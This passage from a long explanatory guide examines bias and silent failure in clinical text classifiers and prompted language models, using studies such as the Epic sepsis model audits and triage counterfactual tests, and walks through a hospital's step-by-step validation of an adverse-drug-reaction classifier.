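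Overall accuracy rises from 77.5% to 82%, so the hospital would probably consider the change a success. Group B is worse off among the cases the classifier still answers, although more of its patients now get a human decision.

Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them randomly across the groups. The worst group did worse when the real classifiers abstained than when the hypothetical ones did. Each group in the study combines a correct label with the presence or absence of a cue, unlike the patient groups in a usual fairness audit. In one dataset of chest X-rays, for example, many patients with fluid around the lung already have a chest tube, and a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed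 and untreated. On that dataset, abstaining more often sometimes raised the worst group's accuracy slightly and sometimes lowered it.

The same mechanism could make inherited or learned bias cause silent failures in clinical text. If a classifier has learned to link a disease with words that are common in men's notes, it may miss the disease in women with high confidence, and a confidence threshold will not refer those cases to a doctor. No study has yet shown this in a fine-tuned clinical encoder. Sharma and colleagues could not check for it because their test cases lacked demographic details. They consider separate calibration tests for each demographic group a prerequisite for clinical use.

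Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained their models to do well on the worst-performing group instead of on average. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires a group label for each training example, and it reduces the gap between groups before any abstention. A hospital should therefore measure performance gaps first without abstention and then at the abstention threshold it plans to use.

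### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a weakness that emerged after wide deployment involves a sepsis model that does not read notes. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released it in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* explains that the first version was a form of logistic regression that used structured data such as laboratory results and medication. The case is therefore no evidence of how well language models handle notes, but it shows how long a deployed model's weakness can go unreported.

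Epic developed and tested its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's own tests at three sites gave an AUC between 76% and 83%. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 63% for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

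Past research on admitted patients found that the model had a recall of 33% and a precision of 12% at the usual alert threshold. In the Michigan study, sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. At that rate, 1,000 stays would include 70 cases of sepsis. The model would catch 23, miss 47, and raise about 170 false alarms. Staff could see the false alarms, so this failure was only partly silent. The missed cases produced no alert, and finding them required a study that identified sepsis independently of the model.

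The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 65%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with AUCs ranging from 47%, which is worse than chance, to 83%. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A reliable warning would be especially valuable at those hospitals.

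The change of hospital doesn't explain the whole gap between Epic's figures and the outside ones. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically useful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a warning based on that order may come too late to help.

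Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each fine-tuned it. The AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the first version, and the new version did better at every site.

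The new version still needed local checking. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The figures exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues report that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 were still using the original.

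## Whether large prompted models avoid these problems

A hospital can now create a text classifier without labelled notes. It writes an instruction, such as "Does this note describe a fall? Answer yes or no", sends it with the note to a large general model, and stores the reply as a label. Developers call this prompting, and it does not change the model's weights.

Prompting removes some of the problems described above. A model that never trains on a hospital's billing codes cannot learn which patients the billing staff tend to miss, and it cannot overfit a small set of local notes. But prompting does not correct the associations the model already has.

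### The same model, asked in a different way

*Bias after Prompting*, a paper from Apple, tested four general models: Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion weights), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The test sentences mention two occupations and a pronoun, like "The carpenter met the nurse before she left." For each of 40 occupations, the paper measured bias as the rate at which the model chose that occupation when the sentence contained "he", minus the rate for "she". A model that chooses "carpenter" in 80% of the "he" sentences and 30% of the "she" sentences has a bias of 50 percentage points towards men for that occupation.

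They measured this twice, from how the model continued the bare text and from its answers to a multiple-choice question about the same sentences. The averages below use the size of each bias, regardless of its direction.

| Model | Average bias without a prompt | Average bias when prompted | Correlation across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 0.94 |
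| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 27.8 | 0.98 |

(Mistral's prompted figure is doubtful, because the paper prints the same eight results for it as for Llama 3 8B.)

Steed and colleagues found much weaker correlations after fine-tuning, but this hardly conflicts with the Apple team's result. Fine-tuning can overwrite an old association. The Apple team compared each unchanged model with itself, using the same sentences and the same measure, so a high correlation is roughly what one would expect.

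The correlation does not show that one bias causes the other, and the researchers do not claim that it does. Both models' biases follow the mix of men and women in US occupations, so Llama's biases might predict Mistral's answers almost as well as they predict Llama's own. Testing for a cause would require altering the pre-trained model, as Steed and colleagues did.

Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the bias. Prompting cut the average bias of Llama 3 70B by more than half, while the pattern across occupations stayed the same. In the smaller Llama, bias fell from 27.7 points to 7.3 on sentences whose grammar determines who the pronoun refers to, but stayed near 50 on ambiguous ones. This is mildly encouraging for classification, since many notes state the answer explicitly.

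Instructing a model to be fair reduced its bias only slightly. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) told Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality, and its average bias fell from 27.8 to 25.8. Telling it to embrace misogyny raised the figure to 32.8. In the 2025 study, one method worked much better on this model. Asking the question with neutral placeholders and then restoring the original words cut the bias to 5.7 and the correlation to 0.69. On the other three models, the correlation stayed at 0.88 or higher.

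Most prompted models have also already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. For Mistral and Falcon, biases before and after this fine-tuning correlated at 0.98 or more. General instruction data probably contain little that would correct a model's association of carpenters with men. This is consistent with the evidence from image models on cues that new labels don't address.

### Adding one line to a triage record

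None of those sentences is medical, but *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterfactual test on a real classification task, the Emergency Severity Index. Nurses in US emergency departments use this scale to rate urgency from 1 (immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (probably no tests or treatment).

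The researchers had each model rate 352 records of children's emergency visits, then rate them again with a single line added, such as the patient's race or insurance status. They instructed the models in the prompt to disregard race, language, insurance, housing and similar details. One of the ten models was a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B that the team had fine-tuned on 245 handbook cases and about 117,000 machine-written case descriptions with nurses' ratings. They dropped another model because its ratings of an unchanged record matched across all five runs only 4% of the time.

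The table shows how often the added line changed the rating. MedGemma is Google's family of medical models, and GPT-OSS is a pair of open models from OpenAI.

| Model | Race or language added | Income, insurance, neighbourhood or housing added | Race or language added to handbook cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 4.6% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 22.8% | 25.8% | 11.4% |
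| MedLLaMA2-7B | 10.5% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | 12.6% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 40.5% | 41.0% | 29.4% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 71.7% | 70.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.7% | 58.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.8% | 56.8% | 26.3% |

The paper also reports overall rates of 5.3% for the fine-tuned model, 16.0% for the same model without fine-tuning, and about 41% for both MedGemma-27B-IT and GPT-OSS-120B. These do not match the detailed rates for every model, so only the large differences deserve much weight.

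All of these figures overstate bias because the comparison is with a record that has no added line. A changed rating after "White" or "English" counts as much as one after "Hispanic". Adding that the child arrived on an ordinary weekday changed the untuned Qwen model's rating in 19.9% of cases, about as often as adding the child's race did (15.6% to 21.0%). Much of the instability is a reaction to any extra text, a problem that also affected the HIV study by Ma and colleagues.

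Comparing one added line with another gives a better measure. For the untuned model, "stable housing" made the rating less urgent in 18.2% of cases and more urgent in 0.6%, while homelessness made it more urgent in 15.6%. Needing an interpreter raised urgency in 17.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% for English speakers. These differences are real, although they put the disadvantaged children ahead in the queue. In the fine-tuned model, homelessness raised urgency in only 2.8% of cases.

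A model could look unbiased here by ignoring whatever comes last in the record. To rule that out, Aljohani and colleagues added findings that should change the rating.

| Finding added | Rated more urgent, untuned Qwen | Rated more urgent, fine-tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Active seizure | 85.8% | 100% |
| Blue skin, needs help to breathe | 94.6% | 100% |
| Poor circulation and low blood pressure | 84.1% | 94.3% |
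| Severe pain | 63.9% | 89.8% |
| Likely to need several tests and treatments | 35.8% | 39.5% |

Fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to irrelevant details and more sensitive to relevant ones, but adding a line saying that the child arrived during a busy night or weekend still made its rating less urgent in 10.5% of cases. This could delay care on the shifts when staff have least time to notice. If nurses rate some groups of children as less urgent than they are, the model may also have learned that bias from their labels, which adding a line would not reveal.

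Still, replacing this small fine-tuned classifier with a prompted model 17 times its size would have made a hospital's triage ratings much less stable.

### How many answers would have changed anyway

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. They put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of each question, using six combinations of race and sex. In 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%), the answer differed from the one given without the phrase.

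| Model | Correct answers | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 16.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 59.3% |

The last column averages 36%, not 20.3%. Each figure is a multiple of 1/150, so the column most likely gives the share of questions on which at least one of the six phrases changed the answer.

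The test has two serious weaknesses. Some of the phrases contradicted the question, producing openings such as "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". The researchers also ran the models at a setting that adds randomness to each reply, and did not report how often the answer changed when the question stayed the same. The least accurate models changed their answers most, as they would if they were often guessing.

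Young and Matthews measured this background noise directly in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026). They described patients in pain to 17 models and asked for a pain rating from 0 to 10 and a decision about opioids. When Mistral's Ministral 3 received an identical prompt twice, its decision to recommend a strong opioid changed 17% of the time. When the patient's race or sex differed between the prompts, the decision changed 19% of the time. That is only 2 percentage points more, so the 19% figure alone would overstate the effect of race or sex.

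None of the 1,386 comparisons between white men and other groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. Six differences were significant under a more lenient correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. The opioid results are less precise. On the 50 cases, most differences were demonstrably smaller than ten percentage points, but a study of six cases could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

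The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open model released in October 2026. This was the most careful test, and it is evidence against the idea that current models routinely rate a patient's pain by race. It covered only race and sex, in short case descriptions with short answers. A pilot study also showed that such a test can easily miss bias. When the description included the patient's own pain score, the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their replies instead of judging the pain themselves.

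Other tasks gave less reassuring results. In the earlier *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Young and Matthews swapped patients' gender and first name in emergency triage cases. Between 9.9% and 43.8% of ratings changed, depending on the model. Noise explains some of those changes, but random changes should go in both directions about equally often, and Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tended to rate women as less urgent than men.

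In the largest test, from 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They also recommended urgent care more often for Black and homeless patients, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

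Race may affect models' decisions less now than it did in those earlier models, but social circumstances still affect them. Young and Matthews cite a 2026 triage study that compared the priorities models assigned with patients' later outcomes. Mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Huang and colleagues' results on stigmatising wording are consistent with this.

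### Whether medical training helps

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models in 15 languages and found that those with medical training did worse on fairness than those without it. In one test, the models filled a blank in a clinical sentence, and the researchers counted how often the models chose a gender-neutral word. In another, the researchers asked the models which of two patients, such as a rich one and a poor one, should get scarce treatment, and counted how often the models refused to choose.

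| Model | Gender-neutral words | Refusals to rank patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.3% | 44.5% |
| MMed-Llama (medical) | 33.8% | 36.6% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (medical) | 32.0% | 36.1% |
| UltraMedical (medical) | 28.5% | 35.6% |

These figures are for widely used languages such as English, Hindi and Arabic. The medical models did worse than Llama 3.2 3B, a small general model, so their size does not explain the result. The even smaller Qwen 2 1.5B scored lower than the medical models on both measures. The tests also reward a cautious style of reply, which companies train into their commercial models. A model that declines to rank a rich and a poor patient may still treat them differently in an ordinary note.

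MedGemma's results add to the doubt about medical training in general. MedGemma was the most stable model on the exam questions, but its two 27-billion-parameter versions were among the least stable in the triage audit.

### From English to Hausa

Prompted models have no local training set, but they can still encounter text unlike their training data. Language is the clearest example. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. The task was question answering rather than classification. One question described a child with malaria who could not drink, and another asked whether a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months could stop treatment.

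Five of the models were small enough to run on ordinary hardware without an internet connection: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, MedGemma 4B and BioMistral. The sixth was a frontier model that the researchers accessed through Google's Gemini service. Two Hausa speakers scored every answer against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for correct down to −1 for harmful.

| | English | Hausa |
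|---|---|---|
| Local models, average score | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Local models, harmful answers | 5% | 38% |
| Gemini, average score | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Gemini, harmful answers | 0% | 0% |

The 38% depends on what counts as harm. The two raters often disagreed about garbled or evasive replies to an emergency. The researchers afterwards adopted a rule that counts such replies as harmful only in emergencies, which lowers the figure to 25%. The medical models did no better in Hausa than the general ones.

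Gemini's clean record rests on very few answers, because some of its requests failed. The study scored 128 answers, and five local models with 24 questions each account for 120 of them, which leaves eight for Gemini. The published averages for each disease match exactly if those eight were the tuberculosis questions, four in each language. With no harmful answers out of four, the true rate of harmful answers in Hausa could be as high as about 50%. The difference in quality is more convincing, since the local models averaged only about 0.05 on the same tuberculosis questions in Hausa.

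Some failures were obvious. MedGemma 4B timed out on most of the Hausa questions, and Llama 3.1 sometimes replied in Swahili. A classifier built on the same model might hide that mix-up between languages, because it would return only one of its usual labels.

### What improves with stronger models

Stronger models appear to perform better in unfamiliar languages, and they are better at declining to answer when they lack the information, which an ordinary encoder classifier cannot do. Ghosh and colleagues asked about drugs approved in 2025, after the models' training had ended, and told the models to decline if they did not recognize the drug. In widely used languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 91% of the time and GPT-4o mini 95%, while the three medical models declined 29% to 39% of the time. An unknown drug name is an easy cue to decline, but a familiar word with a different local meaning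 provides no such cue. The prompted models in the study by Landi and colleagues also did worse on another hospital's notes.

Size alone is a poor guide to a model's strength. In the triage audit, GPT-OSS-120B was about as unstable as the version one sixth its size, and both large MedGemma models were worse than the small one. None of these clinical tests included the most capable models available in late 2026, and the commercial models in the pain study were the smaller, cheaper versions. Nobody has shown that better models have reduced the remaining reactions to homelessness or psychiatric history, though they may well have.

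A prompted model can also fail silently when it is moved to a different system, a risk that a hospital with its own encoder can avoid. Young and Matthews ran the same Gemma 3 model as a compressed copy on their own workstation and as a full-precision copy on a commercial service. The pain ratings were almost identical, but for white male patients, the share of replies recommending the high opioid dose was 6% on the workstation and 31% on the service. The software and prompt format also differed, so the cause is uncertain. A hospital that switched from one to the other might not notice the change, because the model name and form of output would be the same.

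## How to test a classifier before clinical use

A hospital cannot tell from published results how well a classifier will work on the hospital's own notes. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most expensive, so that the hospital can reject an unsuitable classifier before spending much on it. All of them use the same invented example.

A hospital writes 24,000 discharge summaries a year. It wants to flag those that describe an adverse drug reaction, so that a pharmacist can add the reaction to the patient's allergy record. Nobody will check the unflagged summaries for reactions. The hospital is considering a classifier fine-tuned from Bio_ClinicalBERT at a university hospital, where 15% of the labelled summaries described a reaction. The developers report a recall of 92% and a specificity of 95%.

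### What each error costs

The hospital starts by writing down who will use the output, what they will do with it and what each kind of error costs. A missed reaction may mean that the patient gets the same drug again. A false alarm costs a pharmacist a few minutes. If C_miss and C_false are the two costs, flagging a note is worthwhile when the probability of a reaction exceeds

t = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

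Suppose a committee decides that one missed reaction is as bad as 19 needless reviews. The threshold for review is then 1/20, or 5%. This threshold is right only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, which the hospital has yet to check.

The committee also sets its pass marks before anyone has seen a result. Tang and colleagues called an 18-point loss of accuracy slight, and a hospital that has already paid for a classifier will also be tempted to describe a large loss as small.

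| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Recall, all patients | at least 75% |
| Recall, each group that makes up a tenth or more of patients | at least 75% |
| Precision | at least 40% |
| Predictions that change when a note names the patient's group | at most 2 points more than with a neutral detail |

The first three marks apply to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, so a classifier cannot pass by doing well on a handful of cases.

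### Comparing local notes with the training domain

Much of this comparison needs no labels and little reading. In *Practical Considerations for Developing Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems*, Tamang, Humbert-Droz and colleagues (2023) examined the lengths and dates of 50 million notes from US rheumatology practices. The average note had 30 words, and the most common length was two words. Some notes were dated as early as 1800 or as late as 8018. A classifier trained on full-length letters would have assigned a label to every two-word note.

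The hospital should compare note types, authors, section headings, patients' ages and the share of notes with the condition. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) suggests also asking whether the model relies on information that centres collect differently.

In the example, the count of note lengths reveals a problem. The classifier reads only the first 512 tokens of a text, but the typical local summary has 1,100 and lists drug reactions on its last page. The hospital changes its software to put the drug reactions section first. It does this before the labelled test because the test has to cover the system that will run in practice.

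### Why the hospital needs its own labels

Some methods estimate a classifier's accuracy at a new site without labels from that site. They give more weight to labelled examples from the old site that resemble the new site's texts. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) explain that the resulting estimate can be too optimistic because the weighting corrects only for differences that the model's vectors capture. It misses facts outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, and details in the text that are lost when the model turns it into numbers. Lin and colleagues add a margin for these hidden differences, but the hospital would have to assume how strong they are. Their work concerns language models in general, but the problem is probably no smaller in medicine, where a note's author matters so much.

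The labels should come from clinicians who read the notes without seeing the classifier's output. A second clinician should read some of the same notes, because a recall of 90% means little if two readers often disagree about what counts as a reaction. The hospital must also decide whether to evaluate the classifier by mention, by document or by patient, a distinction made by Tamang and colleagues. If a summary mentions a rash from penicillin three times and the classifier recognises two of them, its recall is 67% by mention and 100% by patient. Recall by patient is more useful to a pharmacist, who needs to see only one mention of the reaction.

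### How many notes to read

Recall depends only on the notes that really describe a reaction, so the number of those determines how precise the estimate is. For a recall r and a margin of error w, the number of positive cases needed is about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / w²

With r = 0.90 and w = 0.05, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 cases. If 7% of notes describe a reaction, clinicians must read about 2,000 notes to find that many. The last column shows how many notes, drawn at random from all patients, they must read to get the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of patients.

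| Aim | Positive cases | Notes to read | Notes to read for a group of one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of 0.90, to within 10 points | 35 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Recall of 0.90, to within 5 points | 138 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Recall of 0.90, to within 3 points | 384 | 5,500 | 55,000 |
| Detecting a gap between 0.90 and 0.80 | 196 in each group | 5,600 (two equal groups) | 28,000 |

The last row assumes that the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome category, which fits the second row.

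If the hospital can identify the smaller group's notes in advance, it can read 2,000 notes from that group alone instead of 20,000 overall. This works only if the group has that many notes. The example hospital writes 2,400 summaries a year for a group of this size, so 2,000 is ten months' worth. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, it would be more than eight years' worth.

Reviewers can also save time by reading mostly notes to which the classifier gives a middling probability, since errors should be concentrated there. But such a sample would contain few or none of the confident misses, which a hospital most needs to find.

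### The first results

Two clinicians at the example hospital read 2,000 recent summaries, chosen at random. At three minutes each, this takes 100 hours, plus the time for double reading. They find 140 reactions.

They first use the labels to check the classifier's probabilities. These add up to 180 expected reactions, so they are too high on average, as expected given that reactions were about twice as common in the training notes. After correction for prevalence, a true risk of 5% at this hospital corresponds to a classifier probability of about 11%, so the hospital sets its threshold there. If it had used 5% without checking, pharmacists would have received many more flags than the committee considered worthwhile.

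At the corrected threshold, the classifier finds 119 of the 140 reactions and raises 93 false alarms. Recall is 85% (confidence interval 79% to 91%) and precision is 56% (49% to 63%). Both pass, although recall is clearly below the published 92%.

A classifier can score lower at a new site because the patients are different, even if the classifier itself is not at fault. Van Calster and colleagues describe an external test of 104 models for heart and circulatory disease, in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for differences between the patient groups raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the loss arose because the new patients were more alike. The unadjusted score is still the one that describes how well a classifier works on the hospital's own patients.

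### Results by patient group

About a tenth of the example hospital's patients need an interpreter. The random sample contains 14 reactions among these patients, and the classifier finds nine of them. That is 64%, with a confidence interval of 39% to 84%, compared with 87% for everyone else. The difference might be due to chance or to a serious fault in the classifier.

Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) showed in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers* how little such small samples can establish. A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, here the starting weights and the order of the training notes. They trained classifiers on MIMIC-III notes to predict death in hospital and 25 conditions, using 1,000 different pairs of seeds, and kept only those whose overall AUC on validation data was within one point of the best. These classifiers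 still varied widely in how well they performed for particular groups, especially small ones.

The test set for predicting death contained 1,860 white patients, 226 Black, 84 Hispanic and 49 Asian. At MIMIC's overall death rate, about six of the 49 Asian patients would have died. If a new random seed moved one of those six from the top of the risk ranking to the bottom, the group's AUC would fall by about 17 points.

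Choosing the fairest seed did not work either. For most tasks, a classifier's fairness on the validation patients predicted its fairness on the test patients weakly or not at all. When Amir and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, the results for white patients and men varied about as much as those for minorities. Much of the apparent unfairness was therefore noise from small samples. (The paper calls the classifiers fine-tuned, but its learning rate is hundreds of times the usual one for BERT, so the encoder may have been frozen.)

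A gap that a developer reports for 50 patients is almost no evidence either way. If the developer retrains the classifier, even on the same notes, the hospital has to repeat the group tests, because the overall score can stay the same while the scores for some groups change.

The example hospital therefore reads another 2,000 summaries, all from patients who needed an interpreter. The classifier finds 98 of 140 reactions, or 70% (62% to 78%), and fails the test. The misses suggest that it has trouble with reactions reported in a relative's words, such as "daughter says he came up in spots with the last tablets", which are common in these summaries. The hospital decides that pharmacists will read all of these patients' summaries themselves, which takes about ten hours a month, and continues testing the classifier for the other patients.

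### Fairness that stays behind

The developers may have checked their classifier for gaps between groups, or corrected them. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, found that neither step ensures that a classifier will be fair at another site. They studied photographs and coded records rather than notes, but their explanation isn't specific to those kinds of data.

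Their first model classified skin conditions from photographs and was trained on cases from 17 US sites. On new US cases, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was 12.86 points. To find out why, the researchers compared the US and Colombian patients' ages, how common each condition was among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs of patients who matched in age, sex and condition. All three differed. For instance, the Colombian patients were older, and some conditions were more common among them. Most methods meant to preserve fairness at a new site assume that only one of these things changes.

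The second model used coded records from MIMIC-III to predict which patients would spend more than three days in intensive care. The researchers trained it on a hospital's general units and tested it on the same hospital's heart units. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about seven points in both sets of units, but in the general units the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other patients, and in the heart units it was more accurate for them.

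The researchers then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units. The gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 there, but rose to 11.4 in the heart units. The heart units had a different pattern of errors from the one the correction was designed for, so it left their patients worse off than no correction would have. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used. A hospital that buys a "debiased" classifier should test it by group, as it would any other classifier.

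### Altered notes and notes that do not belong

The next tests use inputs that the hospital makes or selects. For the counterfactual test, staff add a phrase naming the patient's race, sex or language to copies of 300 labelled summaries, and a neutral detail, such as the day of the week, to separate copies. In the example, the neutral detail changes 2% of the predictions and the group phrases change 2% to 3%, so the classifier passes. If none of the 300 predictions had changed, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1%, by the statistical rule that zero events in n trials are compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n.

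Adding "interpreter present" also changes the classifier's output very little, but the classifier misses far more reactions among patients who needed an interpreter, so a hospital that ran only this test would have wrongly concluded that the classifier was fair.

A matched test can show whether a classifier depends on cues unrelated to the condition. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex and similar traits, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. To test a classifier that reads notes, the hospital can match on ward, template and the author's specialty.

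Finally, staff feed in documents that the classifier should never receive, such as operation reports, letters in Spanish, blank templates and two-word notes, to check whether the software around it keeps them out. In the example, the classifier labels 22 of 50 operation reports as describing a reaction, apparently because they mention precautions against one. The hospital adds a filter on note type and a minimum length. Detectors for unfamiliar text can also help.

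### Running the classifier unseen

Archived notes differ from live ones in ways that are easy to overlook, so a classifier also needs a silent trial, in which it processes real notes as they arrive but nobody who treats patients sees the output. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, by Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, describes this trial as a second stage after tests on historical data. The software records each output, and evaluators later compare it with what was clinically true. NYUTron's 2022 trial on live discharges worked in much the same way.

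The example hospital runs the classifier for a month on 1,800 summaries without showing staff its output, and clinicians again read them all. The classifier finds 97 of the 126 reactions, or 77% (70% to 84%), and fails the test. The hospital traces the failure to timing. In the archive, each summary includes any later additions. In live use, the classifier reads the summary as soon as a doctor signs it, and 13 of the reactions appear only in a note that a pharmacist adds the next day. The hospital has the classifier wait two days before reading each summary and repeats the trial, and it finds 109 of 126 reactions, or 87% (81% to 92%).

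Youssef and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning the model on the notes from the silent period, and say that even a small amount of local data can help. But fine-tuning produces a new classifier, which the hospital then needs to test on fresh notes, since it would score misleadingly well on the ones it was trained on.

A silent trial cannot show whether patients benefit. Pharmacists might ignore the flags, or review them too late to stop the patient from getting the drug again. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap* treats such a trial as a step between tests on old data and a study of clinical effects, and *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that technical measures often fail to predict those effects.

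### Limits that stop its use

Before launch, the hospital writes down what will make it switch the classifier off and who has the authority to do so. Some limits come from the test results, in which the classifier flagged about 11% of notes. In a month with 1,800 notes, chance alone should almost never take that share below 8.6% or above 13%, so the hospital switches the classifier off if the share leaves this range and keeps it off until someone has found the reason. A steady share is weak evidence that the classifier still works, because new misses and new false alarms can cancel out. The hospital therefore also commits to labelling a fresh sample at fixed intervals and switching the classifier off if recall falls below the original pass mark. If the note template or the classifier version changes, the hospital returns the classifier to the silent trial.

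The approval should also expire on a set date. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery and was evaluated on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, nearly three times the actual 2.8%. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that watched only AUC would have missed the growing error.

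### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Three recent guidelines can help a hospital judge a developer's paper before the hospital spends 100 hours reading notes. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that any study of a clinical prediction model should report. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts the list to language models, with 19 main items. The table compares what the guidelines require on points that matter to a hospital adopting a classifier.

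| Topic | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Purpose, target population and users | The same, plus the level of autonomy or human oversight |
| Age of the data | Start and end dates for patients | Dates of the oldest and newest text |
| Labels | Whether the method was consistent across social groups; assessors' qualifications | Labelling instructions, number and background of labellers, and their agreement |
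| Training and test data | Differences in setting, eligibility, outcome and inputs | A comparison of clinical variables, if available, for some study types |
| Sample size | A justification, with any calculation | Numbers of patients and outcomes, without a justification |
| Patient groups | Results with confidence intervals for key groups | No separate item for results by group |

It is unclear whether TRIPOD+AI or TRIPOD-LLM applies to a classifier built on an encoder. In TRIPOD-LLM, Gallifant and colleagues describe large language models as generative models that predict the next word, which would exclude BERT and its descendants. Yet they count classification among the tasks they cover, and one of their examples of a language model in a hospital is the NYUTron study, which used an encoder. Developers of such classifiers would do best to follow TRIPOD+AI and add the items on text and labelling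 from TRIPOD-LLM. If they followed only TRIPOD-LLM, they could leave out whether the test was large enough and how the results differed between groups, which the example hospital most needed to know.

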